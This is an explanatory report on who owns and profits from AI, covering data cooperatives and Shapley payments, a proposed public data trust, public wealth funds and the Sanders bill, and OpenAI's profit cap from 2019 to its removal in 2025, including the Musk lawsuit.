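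Burnat and Davidson's partial solution is to group similar data and pay for each group only once. In tests on artificial data, people who submitted copies or near-copies under false names earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly with an ordinary Shapley rule, and 0.96 times with grouping. Grouping doesn't catch someone who splits different recordings between accounts. Detecting that takes other evidence, such as identity checks, which a cooperative that knows its members can do more easily than an open marketplace.

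The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation requires the value of a model trained on each possible group of contributors, and twenty people can form more than a million groups. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, which samples random orders in which people could join and stops adding data once more would make almost no difference. Publishing a score can also compromise privacy by revealing something about the data behind it. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) concludes that the random noise needed to hide whether a person's data was in the pool would probably drown out the scores.

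Members can also gain by misstating the burden of sharing data, such as effort or lost privacy, if the cooperative uses their reports to decide how much data to take from each person. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, found this problem with both leave-one-out and Shapley payments. They recommend a rule from auction theory under which people do best by telling the truth, but it is designed to pay sellers no more than is needed to keep them honest, which conflicts with a cooperative's purpose. A cruder rule that members understand, such as equal shares plus a bonus for accents the pool lacks, may work better in practice.

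### A public trust for training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national data trust that, unlike a cooperative, would mostly not need to recruit members. The trust would collect text and images from the internet, along with the feedback that paid workers give to AI models. It would license this data to commercial developers for a percentage of the revenue from their models, and its trustees would act for the public. To obtain the private data that companies such as Google hold, the government could invite users to transfer it or order the companies to hand it over.

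The royalties would go into funds for people whose work developers use or whose jobs AI threatens. Revenue from an image model might pay for grants to artists, much as Canada's levy on blank recording media supports musicians. Chan and colleagues set no rate, but a royalty of 2% on revenue of $10 billion would raise $200 million a year. The developer would owe the royalty even while making a loss, and would pay it before distributing anything to investors. Under a return cap or a windfall clause, by contrast, the public gets nothing until the company is extremely successful.

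The trust could also set conditions for using its data, such as outside audits or limits on how developers release their models. It would therefore have some say over developers' decisions as well as a claim on their money.

The trust's main problem is that developers can collect data from the internet without going through it. Chan and colleagues think a ban on this would be unworkable. They propose instead that developers promise to use only the trust's data, and that the trust check whether they do. The trust would hide signatures in its data, each pairing an unusual input with a secret response. A model trained on the data should give the secret response when the trust enters the input. The trust would also ask for copies of the model saved during training and repeat parts of the training to find out whether the developer had used other data.

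Chan and colleagues admit they don't know whether any signature method would meet all their requirements, and that the checks would need a lot of computing power. If a developer ran the final model on its own machines and let nobody else see it, the trust could do little to confirm that it was the same model the trust had checked.

Developers would also need a reason to make the promise. Legislation could require it, or the trust could offer a label like the Fair Trade mark. The trust might also offer developers legal certainty. Most material on the internet has no licence attached, so its authors keep all rights by default. A government could empower the trust to license this material. Developers would welcome that, but some authors would object to a public body licensing their work without asking them.

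Chan and colleagues warn that companies or governments might gain control of the trust, and that it would lose bargaining power if developers could train models on data that other models generate. They suggest making the trust as independent as a central bank and funding it partly from royalties. They want a board with diverse views that reports to the legislature, but they leave the details of the trust's governance to others.

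### A share in the model

Contributors could also ask for a stake in what the developer builds. Jia and colleagues suggest that people could form a data union around a particular AI task and receive a percentage of the resulting model's revenue. CIP's talk *Co-owning the Future with Data Cooperatives @ Stanford HAI* raised the possibility that cooperatives could lead to co-ownership of AI models.

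A share of revenue and a share of ownership give contributors different rights. Suppose the speakers' cooperative could take either $5 million now, or $1 million now and 3% of the voice assistant's revenue. If the product makes $200 million in revenue, the second offer is worth $7 million. If it fails, the cooperative has only the $1 million. Neither offer includes a vote. With 3% of the developer's ordinary shares, the cooperative would have a claim to part of what is left after the developer pays everything it owes, and usually some votes, but the other shareholders could easily outvote it.

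A licence that forbids voice cloning would give members more control over that use than 3% of the shares would, because they could sue if the developer broke it. It would not help with uses that nobody foresaw at signing, unless it also required the developer to ask permission for new ones. A developer would probably pay less for a licence with these restrictions, so members would have to decide how much income to give up for them.

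## The case that ownership rules are too weak or too costly

Some critics of return caps and data cooperatives want fewer constraints on AI developers. They argue that a company that limits its investors' profits, or pays for data that its rivals take for free, will lose to those rivals. Other critics want stricter constraints and argue that neither model limits the main sources of developers' power.

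### Capital and staff

OpenAI became the best-known critic of its own cap on investor returns. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. Five years later, in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing in AI. It wrote that investors wanted to back the company but "at this scale of capital, need conventional equity".

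A cap on returns lowers the value of a stake, so investors put in less money or ask for something in return. With less money, the company buys fewer chips, trains a weaker model and finds it harder to raise the next round. Meanwhile, its largest rivals can pay for much of their AI work with profits from other businesses. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent an estimated $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, 2026).

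Staff respond to a cap in the same way. Suppose an engineer has offers from two companies, and each offer includes shares with a 1% chance of making her $50 million. The shares in each offer are worth $500,000 on average. If one company caps her gain at $10 million, its shares are worth only $100,000, and it must add $400,000 in pay to match the other offer.

The public could therefore end up with a larger share of a much smaller company. Suppose an uncapped developer would distribute $500 billion over its lifetime, and a charity that owns 10% of its ordinary shares would get $50 billion. If investors' returns were capped at ten times their investment, the charity would instead get whatever was left after investors reached the cap. The table shows how much the capped company would have to distribute for the charity to still get $50 billion.

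| Raised from investors | Most that investors can receive | Distributions needed for the charity to get $50 billion | As a share of the uncapped company's $500 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 billion | $20 billion | $70 billion | 14% |
| $20 billion | $200 billion | $250 billion | 50% |
| $45 billion | $450 billion | $500 billion | 100% |
| $100 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,050 billion | 210% |

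If the company needs only $2 billion, the cap could shrink it by 86% before the charity ended up with less. If it needs $100 billion, the charity gets less under the cap even if the cap doesn't affect the company's growth. The objection is therefore much stronger for a company that needs as much capital as today's leading AI developers. Such a company could offer later investors a lower multiple, as OpenAI planned to do, but that would deter more of them.

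The reply that a cap takes effect only in extreme outcomes is strongest for people who invest late. Someone who buys in when a company is worth $200 billion reaches a tenfold cap only if it grows to $2 trillion, assuming no new shares are issued. But for a company of a given size, the amount investors expect to lose under a cap equals the amount the charity can expect to gain for the public, so a cap that costs investors almost nothing also brings in almost nothing for the charity.

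OpenAI's fundraising is ambiguous evidence on whether capping returns deters investors. In 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion with its cap still in place, in what Fortune (2024) called the largest venture capital round in history. But ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had promised investors it would remove the cap within two years, so the round shows only that investors would accept a cap they expected to disappear. Fortune also suggested that some investors may have stayed away because of the cap and the company's structure, but this evidence doesn't separate the effect of the cap from that of the nonprofit's control.

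A more serious worry is that the most advanced AI would come from companies with no cap on returns. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which called for OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". On this view, OpenAI could fall behind and still achieve its mission if AGI went well for humanity. But the leading developer would be a company that had promised the public less. A cap on every developer would remove the disadvantage to capped companies, but only governments could impose one, and it would work much like a tax.

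### Chips, talent and political access

Critics who want stricter constraints doubt that money is the right target. They think developers' power comes from their computing capacity, the people who know how to use it, their unreleased models and their access to politicians. For example, a developer could train a model that does much of the developer's research, and keep it for internal use. Even if the developer capped its investors' returns and had paid everyone who supplied data, its managers alone would decide what the model works on.

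Some of these critics also distrust nonprofit control. In Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen says OpenAI's arrangement had "failed to uphold the enterprise's nonprofit mission". He accuses the company of rushing risky products to market more than Microsoft and Google, which have ordinary shareholders. This is a campaigner's judgement, but if he is right, OpenAI's unusual ownership did not make it more careful.

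Supporters of cooperatives concede much of this. Scholz and Tortorici, in *Cooperative AI?*, write that large technology companies have a "near-total monopoly" on the computing resources, research money and talent that AI needs. They also cite the geographer David Harvey, who argues that cooperatives are too local to challenge companies that operate worldwide. Growth brings other problems. Mondragon, a Basque network and the world's best-known group of cooperatives, became a multinational, but most of its workers are not members. A data cooperative that tried to build its own leading models would need far more money than its members could supply, and might have to make similar compromises.

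Data may also be a small part of a developer's costs. If a developer spends $10 billion on chips and $200 million on data, doubling the price of data raises the total by only about 2%. But a cheap input can still give its owners a lot of influence. A missing $5 part can stop a car factory if only one supplier makes it. This objection is weaker if developers can't easily replace the data that people withhold.

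Vincent and colleagues reply that better data can partly substitute for more computing power. They also see a use for unsold data, because outsiders can test a model properly only with material that was not used to train it. A group of hospitals, for example, could hold back some patient records and use them to check a diagnostic model. This would give the group a role in oversight even if it never won a licence fee. The records would not help with an unreleased model, however, unless the developer agreed to the test or the law required it.

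Scholz and Tortorici want cooperatives to share equipment and costs, and to form joint ventures with public bodies. A city might contribute money and legitimacy in return for a stake too small to give it control. These arrangements could make computing power affordable, but only if governments were willing to pay for it.

### Objections to owning data

Other critics argue that data ownership turns privacy into a commodity, even when the owners bargain well. Most countries forbid people to sell their votes, partly because the poor would be under the most pressure to sell. In the voice-recording example, a member who is behind on her rent has more reason to accept $49.50 than one with savings, so privacy could become something that mainly richer people keep.

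Defenders of cooperatives answer that the members decide together and can refuse to sell. Scholz and Tortorici say cooperatives treat data as a shared resource rather than a source of private profit. The speakers' cooperative could forbid voice cloning at any price, so that no member would have to choose between protecting her voice and paying her rent. This defence works better for a cooperative funded by members' dues than for one that needs licence fees to survive.

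Collective ownership could also restrict access to knowledge that is now open. Garrido-Merchán cites the legal scholar James Boyle, who compared expanding intellectual property to fencing off common land. If scientists formed a group to license their papers, a small university laboratory might need permission to train a model on work it can now use freely. An organisation representing volunteers might also charge for access to work they wrote for everyone.

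Vincent and colleagues reply that the richest actors gain the most from public information. They also expect some people to stop contributing to open science and free software if private companies get most of the benefit. They don't think open AI models would solve the problem, because the best models may remain closed and profiting from the open ones takes capital.

A nurse who reads a free medical paper is no worse off because a drug company has read it too. Restricting the paper might reduce the company's relative power, but it could also leave the nurse unable to read it. A cooperative could avoid some of this harm by letting people read its material for free and charging only for AI training.

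Garrido-Merchán's defence of restrictions draws on Elinor Ostrom's Nobel prize-winning research on shared resources. Ostrom found fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for centuries because a defined community set rules for using them. Copying a dataset does not use it up, but someone still has to store it, correct it and record where it came from. Rules that make users contribute to this work could keep a dataset available for longer.

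Licence fees meant to limit the largest developers could also protect them from competition, because smaller companies would find the fees harder to afford. The News Corp deal is worth about $50 million a year. Ten licences at that price would cost a developer that brings in $20 billion a year 2.5% of its revenue, while a startup with $20 million in revenue could not afford one.

Vincent and colleagues suggest licences that let everyone except market leaders use the data freely. Chan and colleagues propose a royalty set as a percentage of revenue, which would also cost small developers less. But a market leader could still benefit from the free data by buying a startup or training on the output of a startup's model. The licence would have to forbid both, and the second would be hard to detect.

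### Taxes and public wealth funds

Most alternatives to ownership rules, such as taxes, rely on government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a June 2026 essay that taxes on the relevant companies, or a higher tax on capital gains, could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour (quoted in Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Unlike a voluntary cap, a tax could cover every developer in a country, and it could raise money long before any of them became enormously profitable. But it would mainly affect who gets the money and would leave developers to make their own decisions.

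In a public wealth fund, the government holds shares or other assets and the public receives some of the income. Alaska built one from oil revenue. Fortune (2026) reports that it is worth $91 billion, has paid residents dividends since 1982, and is set to pay them $1,200 each in 2026. A national fund was still at an early stage in 2025. President Trump raised the idea that February, and in April Congressman Morgan McGarvey's office (2025) announced a bill to create a 25-member commission to study it.

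In 2026 the proposals turned to AI companies. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that the same plan included payments to citizens. On 18 June, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much stronger measure, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which would give a public fund half the shares of every company with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue.

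Under the Senate bill, a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, which would halve the existing owners' stake. Whenever it issued more shares, including those it gives to employees, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund. The fund would get half of each class of share, so a founder who held 60% of the votes through special shares would keep 30%.

Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent, four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's lists. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. The fund's board representatives could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The bill therefore addresses company decisions as well as money.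 Its effect on political influence is less clear, because it would reduce private fortunes but give politicians more power over the companies.

Tom's Hardware reports that Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay each American $1,000 a year. The bill allows annual spending of 5% of the fund's value, or $350 billion, which would cover that payment for the country's roughly 340 million people. But Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total for the fund to receive $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many of them were not yet profitable.

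Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and in August the Congressional Research Service noted that companies or their shareholders might challenge it on constitutional grounds. OpenAI discussed a smaller measure, giving the government 5% of its shares, and wanted other developers to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks very preliminary, and Tom's Hardware found no sign in July that Google, Meta or Anthropic would join. Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that by October progressives were already considering how to use government stakes in companies for their own goals, ahead of the 2028 election.

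A public stake could also weaken the government's will to regulate. If delaying a dangerous model reduced a $1 trillion company's value by 10%, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $5 billion by ordering the delay, and one with half the shares would lose $50 billion. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. Among critics who want less constraint, the American Action Forum expects, in *An End to AI Competition?*, that government board members would distort companies' incentives. It warns elsewhere that a state shareholder could protect established and well-connected companies from competition.

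### Competition law, regulation and publicly owned AI

Competition law could stop one developer from taking most of the gains or deciding alone how people use AI. It would not make any developer answer to the public, and more competition might make developers less cautious. Sanders's bill contains one such measure, which would require companies that combine AI with other businesses to separate the two. The measure was no closer to becoming law than the rest of the bill. It is mainly meant to ensure that the tax falls only on the AI business, but it could also stop a company from using its advertising profits to outspend smaller AI developers.

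Binding regulation is the most direct way to control developers' decisions, because a government can require safety tests or block a release no matter who owns the company. But profits stay with the owners unless the government also taxes them. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, whose duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In August 2026, the US Congressional Research Service described a reported proposal for an industry body that would regulate AI and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. The US government had already influenced a release without owning shares when it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, days before the company's offer of a 5% stake became public, according to Tom's Hardware.

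Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation is enough, because AI companies have political influence and governments struggle to coordinate rules across borders. Sanders is similarly concerned that the companies can spend money against their opponents in elections. Both points apply equally to taxes and public stakes, which a legislature would also have to approve.

Governments could also own AI systems or the computers that run them. This would give people an alternative that no company controls, though it would reduce companies' profits only if many people used it. Garrido-Merchán points to the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC, which provide publicly funded computing power, and to BigScience, a research collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model on public supercomputers.

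These efforts are small compared with private spending. In 2026 the United Kingdom launched a £500 million fund to invest in AI startups, worth about $675 million according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2025 the four American companies spent that much on AI infrastructure every fourteen hours. China's government has invested in AI for more than a decade, often with a say in companies' decisions. Public ownership of this kind can move concentrated power from companies to the state without giving citizens more control.

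### The facts in dispute

Some of this dispute is about values, such as whether people should be able to sell personal data at all, but much of the rest depends on facts. The investment objection depends on how much a cap itself raises the cost of capital and staff, apart from the effects of nonprofit control or other unusual terms. Experts have testified about how large OpenAI could have grown without outside capital, but that testimony doesn't compare capped with uncapped investment. Another factual question is whether companies keep their caps once investors expect to reach them.

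The objection that money is the wrong target would be weaker if companies with capped profits made noticeably different decisions from their competitors. The main unknowns for data cooperatives are whether enough people will join and stay, whether the cooperatives can cover their costs, and how much worse a developer's models perform when it has to replace their data. The case for public stakes depends on whether governments will restrain companies whose profits they share.

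## Whether a cap survives success: OpenAI from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI is the only large test in AI of whether a company keeps a cap on investors' returns once they might reach it. It adopted the cap in 2019, when it had around 100 employees, and dropped it in October 2025, when the company was worth about $500 billion. It lost billions of dollars in between, so its nonprofit never received any of the profits above the cap that were reserved for it.

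### How the terms changed

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI agreed on each cap privately with the investor or employee, so outsiders could not add them up. In its 2019 announcement, it committed itself "legally and personally" to its mission but did not promise to keep the caps, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

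Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on payments to investors and employees.

The limit for new investors soon fell sharply. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that it was "single digits now". The same post cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. The post describes OpenAI as "a company that tends to negotiate profit caps with investors", which seems fairer than "capped-profit company".

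Evidence of the yearly rise came out in court in May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued both OpenAI and Microsoft, and his lawyer questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. The memo projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM* adds that the figure came with a 20% annual escalator starting in 2025.

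The $92 billion looks more like Microsoft's cap than the target described in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The figure rises at a fixed yearly rate, which a limit might need but a forecast would not, and the rate and starting year match the earlier reports. If it is a cap, Microsoft could collect about seven times its investment at first, $229 billion in total after five yearly increases, and $570 billion after ten.

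Nadella defended the investments by saying they "worked out well because we took the risk". But Microsoft wanted more than profit. In an internal email from April 2022, Nadella worried that Microsoft would become "the next IBM" while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft had also obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020. An investor that gets technology as well as a share of the profits may accept a cap that a pension fund would refuse, so Microsoft's billions are weak evidence that other investors would have invested as much on the same terms.

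### The $272 billion figure

The fullest public account of OpenAI's profit waterfall comes from the Wall Street Journal. Matt Levine's Money Stuff column *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024) relays it, setting out who would receive each layer of the company's lifetime profits.

| Layer of profits | Microsoft | Employees and other investors | Nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First $194 million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
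| Next $17.3 billion | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Everything up to Microsoft's cap | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Everything above that | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Neither company had published Microsoft's cap, so Levine did not know where the third layer ended. He assumed Microsoft could collect ten times the $13.75 billion it had invested, or $137.5 billion. About $13 billion of this would come from the second layer. For Microsoft to collect the other $124.5 billion at 49 cents on the dollar, OpenAI would have to make another $254 billion in profits. The third layer would therefore end at about $272 billion.

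Critics of OpenAI later treated this as an estimate of the cap. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, wrote that Levine "estimated the old profit cap only going up to about $272 billion". But Levine wrote "I don't know what the cap is" and used a guess about Microsoft's limit "illustratively". If that guess is right, $272 billion is the level of total profits at which the nonprofit would start to receive everything, not the sum of all the investors' caps. If Microsoft's limit was instead the $92 billion in the board memo, the same arithmetic gives about $179 billion.

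### The pressure to remove it

By late 2024 OpenAI was arguing publicly that it needed ordinary shares to raise enough money, and it had reportedly promised investors to remove the cap within two years. It may already have raised its latest money on looser terms. Levine guessed that Microsoft's contribution to the October 2024 funding round was "probably more like common equity", and Levine (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that every investor's share of future profits had been capped "until recently".

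OpenAI's first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* asked whether OpenAI now owed $26.6 billion to investors whose money depended on a restructuring, and predicted that the investors would settle for the removal of the caps.

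Investors might have disliked both the limit on their profits and the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. When they could not get rid of both, they went ahead once the limit was gone. The cap therefore seems to have been the bigger obstacle, though they may have thought that the nonprofit would rarely use its control against them.

Microsoft also had leverage, because it could block the restructuring. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, it gave its approval in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. OpenAI therefore needed the consent of an investor whose returns the cap limited, and Microsoft had little reason to consent unless the new terms were at least as good as the old ones.

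### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. All of them own the same kind of stock, and their returns are not capped. With the company valued at $500 billion, the Foundation's stake was worth $130 billion.

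The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price in 2040, fifteen years after the restructuring, is more than ten times its price at the restructuring. If that starting price were $100, for example, the set price would be $1,000.

| Share price in 2040 | Gain per share | Value to the Foundation | Extra shares received |
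| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $900 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| $1,100 | $100 | $1 billion | 0.9 million |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $10 billion | 5 million |
| $5,000 | $4,000 | $40 billion | 8 million |

The example assumes that the Foundation pays no cash and takes its gain in shares. This fits OpenAI's description, in which the Foundation receives more equity the further the price ends above the set price. But the description doesn't include the number of shares the warrant covers, so a reader can't calculate the warrant's payout.

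A tenfold rise over fifteen years means growth of 16.6% a year. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. The Foundation would get nothing from the warrant if the price were twelve times its starting level in 2035 but only nine times in 2040.

The warrant restores a little of what the cap provided, because the public's share of the company grows after an enormous success. But the warrant can add at most a fixed number of shares, 10 million in the example, whereas under the old waterfall the nonprofit was to receive every dollar of profit above the caps.

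### Whether the nonprofit lost value

OpenAI was worth $500 billion at the time of the exchange. If it had paid out that much under the old waterfall, and if Levine's guess about Microsoft is right, the money would have gone to different people than the new shares did.

| Holder | Old waterfall | New shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit | $233 billion | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | $138 billion | $135 billion |
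| Employees and other investors | $129 billion | $235 billion |

The nonprofit's $233 billion is the $228 billion above the $272 billion level, plus $5 billion from its 2% share of the third layer. On these numbers, the nonprofit gave up about $100 billion, nearly all of which went to employees and investors other than Microsoft. That group includes newer investors who were not part of the waterfall Levine described, so some of the group's gain is a return on money it had put in. Microsoft gained or lost little on the day, but its new stake was already worth about as much as Levine had guessed Microsoft could ever collect, and no cap now limits the stake's value.

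The nonprofit's old claim to the surplus was worth more than its 26% shareholding only if the company was worth more than about $368 billion. When the company is worth $272 billion, the shares are worth $71 billion and the old claim is worth nothing. Each dollar of company value above $272 billion adds a dollar to the old claim and 26 cents to the shares, so the gap narrows by 74 cents. Counting the 2% slice lowers the break-even value to about $360 billion.

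That calculation leaves out the warrant, the time it takes to earn the profits, and any new investment. It also depends heavily on Microsoft's limit. The table below repeats the calculation with the figure from the board memo, assuming that the other investors' and employees' claims end when Microsoft's does.

| Microsoft's limit | Profits paid out before the nonprofit gets the rest | Value above which the old claim beats 26% |
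| --- | --- | --- |
| $137.5 billion (Levine's guess) | $272 billion | $368 billion |
| $92 billion (the memo) | $179 billion | $242 billion |
| $229 billion (the memo, after five rises of 20%) | $458 billion | $619 billion |
| $570 billion (the memo, after ten rises) | $1,153 billion | $1,559 billion |

The 20% increases in the cap weakened the nonprofit's old claim on profits more than critics usually acknowledge. If OpenAI had first paid out its profits after ten increases, and those profits totaled $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received only its 2% share, or about $10 billion. Its 26% stake would bring in $130 billion. Under the old cap, the nonprofit would have received more if payouts had started earlier.

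New investment also weakens the case for the old claim. If OpenAI raised another $50 billion with a cap of five times, those investors could collect $250 billion ahead of the nonprofit, raising the $272 billion level to $522 billion. If it instead sold $50 billion of ordinary shares at a value of $500 billion, the Foundation's stake would shrink from 26% to 23.6%. The company value at which the old claim and the Foundation's stake are worth the same would rise to about $684 billion.

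Uncertainty about OpenAI's future, by contrast, raises the value of the nonprofit's old claim. A value of $500 billion is an average over many possible futures, and the old claim was worth most in the best of them. Suppose OpenAI had a 50% chance of paying out $100 billion in total, a 40% chance of $500 billion and a 10% chance of $2,500 billion. The average is still $500 billion, and a 26% stake is still worth $130 billion. With the surplus starting at $272 billion, the old claim would pay nothing in the worst case, $228 billion in the middle case and $2,228 billion in the best. Its average value is $314 billion, most of it from the best case.

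The charge of a vast transfer depends on futures like that one. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely, based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimate that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. On Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, the company would be worth $30.9 trillion. The nonprofit would have received about $30.6 trillion under its old claim, whereas its 26% stake would be worth $8 trillion, not counting the warrant. If the memo's limit had risen by 20% fifteen times, the old claim would still have been worth about $28 trillion.

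These numbers are speculative, but OpenAI itself designed the cap for a world with AGI, in which it told investors it might be hard to know "what role money will play." Anyone who thinks AGI is likely, and likely to make OpenAI extremely rich, has to conclude that the nonprofit gave up trillions of dollars in expectation. But someone who expects OpenAI to become another very large technology company could reasonably think the nonprofit did well.

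OpenAI's defenders reply that the cap was holding the company back. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* imagines a company worth $30 billion under awkward nonprofit governance and $100 billion without it. If a buyer removes that governance and gives the nonprofit 40% of the company, the nonprofit trades a $30 billion asset for a $40 billion one, and the buyer also gains. In *Musk v. Altman*, the law professor John Coates likewise testified that outside investment had increased OpenAI's total value.

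The Foundation's shares were worth $130 billion. Its old claim would have been worth the same in a company worth $402 billion, because the surplus started at $272 billion. So the nonprofit lost nothing in the exchange if keeping the cap would have made OpenAI at least a fifth smaller than it became. That seems plausible for a company that needed so much money so quickly. The break-even reduction is larger if OpenAI grows further. At a value of $2 trillion, the cap would have to have made the company 60% smaller for the nonprofit to break even.

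OpenAI raised a lot of outside money while the caps were in force, including Microsoft's $13 billion, so testimony like Coates's doesn't settle the question. Nobody has published an estimate of how much additional money investors would have refused to provide under a cap.

The timing of the bargain probably hurt the nonprofit. In October 2024 The Information reported that it would receive at least 25% of OpenAI, which was then worth $157 billion. A quarter of that was $39 billion, whereas paying out $157 billion under the old waterfall would have brought the nonprofit less than $3 billion. In an earlier post, *The Mask Comes Off*, Mowshowitz still doubted that 25% was enough, partly because the nonprofit was then expected to give up control too. A year later the company's value had more than tripled, but the nonprofit's share was 26%, barely higher, though it did keep control. About two thirds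 of the growth was above $272 billion, where, if Levine's guess is right, the nonprofit would have received every extra dollar under the old terms.

One advantage of the deal is that the Foundation now has something it can sell. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, stressed in the announcement, *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), that the nonprofit has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the cap, it could have waited decades for a surplus that might never have come.

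### Who could have enforced the cap

The nonprofit owned the right to the surplus, so its directors were the obvious people to defend that right. They consulted independent financial advisers and approved the new terms unanimously. At first, all but one of them also sat on the board of the business.

The public had no contract with OpenAI and could not sue to keep the cap. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. In this case they are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction. One of the review's three aims was to make sure the nonprofit got a fair financial deal.

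Jennings decided not to object, and in return the office obtained eight commitments from OpenAI. Nearly all concern safety and the nonprofit's power over the business. One gives the nonprofit access to OpenAI's technology, research and staff, which has some financial value. None limits what investors can earn. The announcement includes no valuation of the old claim, so the public can't check how the state weighed it against 26%. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who worked with Jennings on the review, also reached an agreement with OpenAI.

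The two offices achieved a lot on control, given that OpenAI had been ready to end the nonprofit's role altogether. But they accepted the financial outcome that investors wanted: according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, "the profit caps are gone."

In 2024, Musk sued as a former donor to challenge OpenAI's change of direction. He claimed that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves at the charity's expense. He sought between $79 billion and $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). The suit was not specifically about the cap, and a win would not necessarily have restored it, but it was the only case to reach a jury on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose for private gain.

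The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not answer that question. Its nine members reached their unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours (Michigan Public, 2026). The verdict was advisory and did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it at once. *Elon Musk loses his case against Sam Altman* (Field, 2026) explains that the statute of limitations barred two of the claims and that a third failed because it depended on one of them.

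The jury and the judge therefore did not decide whether OpenAI held its assets in a charitable trust or had breached one. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a trust. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. He told the Daily Journal that the evidence on the undecided claim was "quite strong in our favor".

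Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact on which the jury had plenty of evidence. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an appeal.

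The ground of the verdict matters for other return caps because a cap might not pay the public anything for twenty years, while a person who objects to a change in the company's structure may have only a few years to sue. Someone who waits to see whether the cap will ever be worth anything can easily miss that deadline. Suing early is also difficult, because it is hard to show how much the public has lost while the surplus is still hypothetical.

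### What the Foundation has and what it spends

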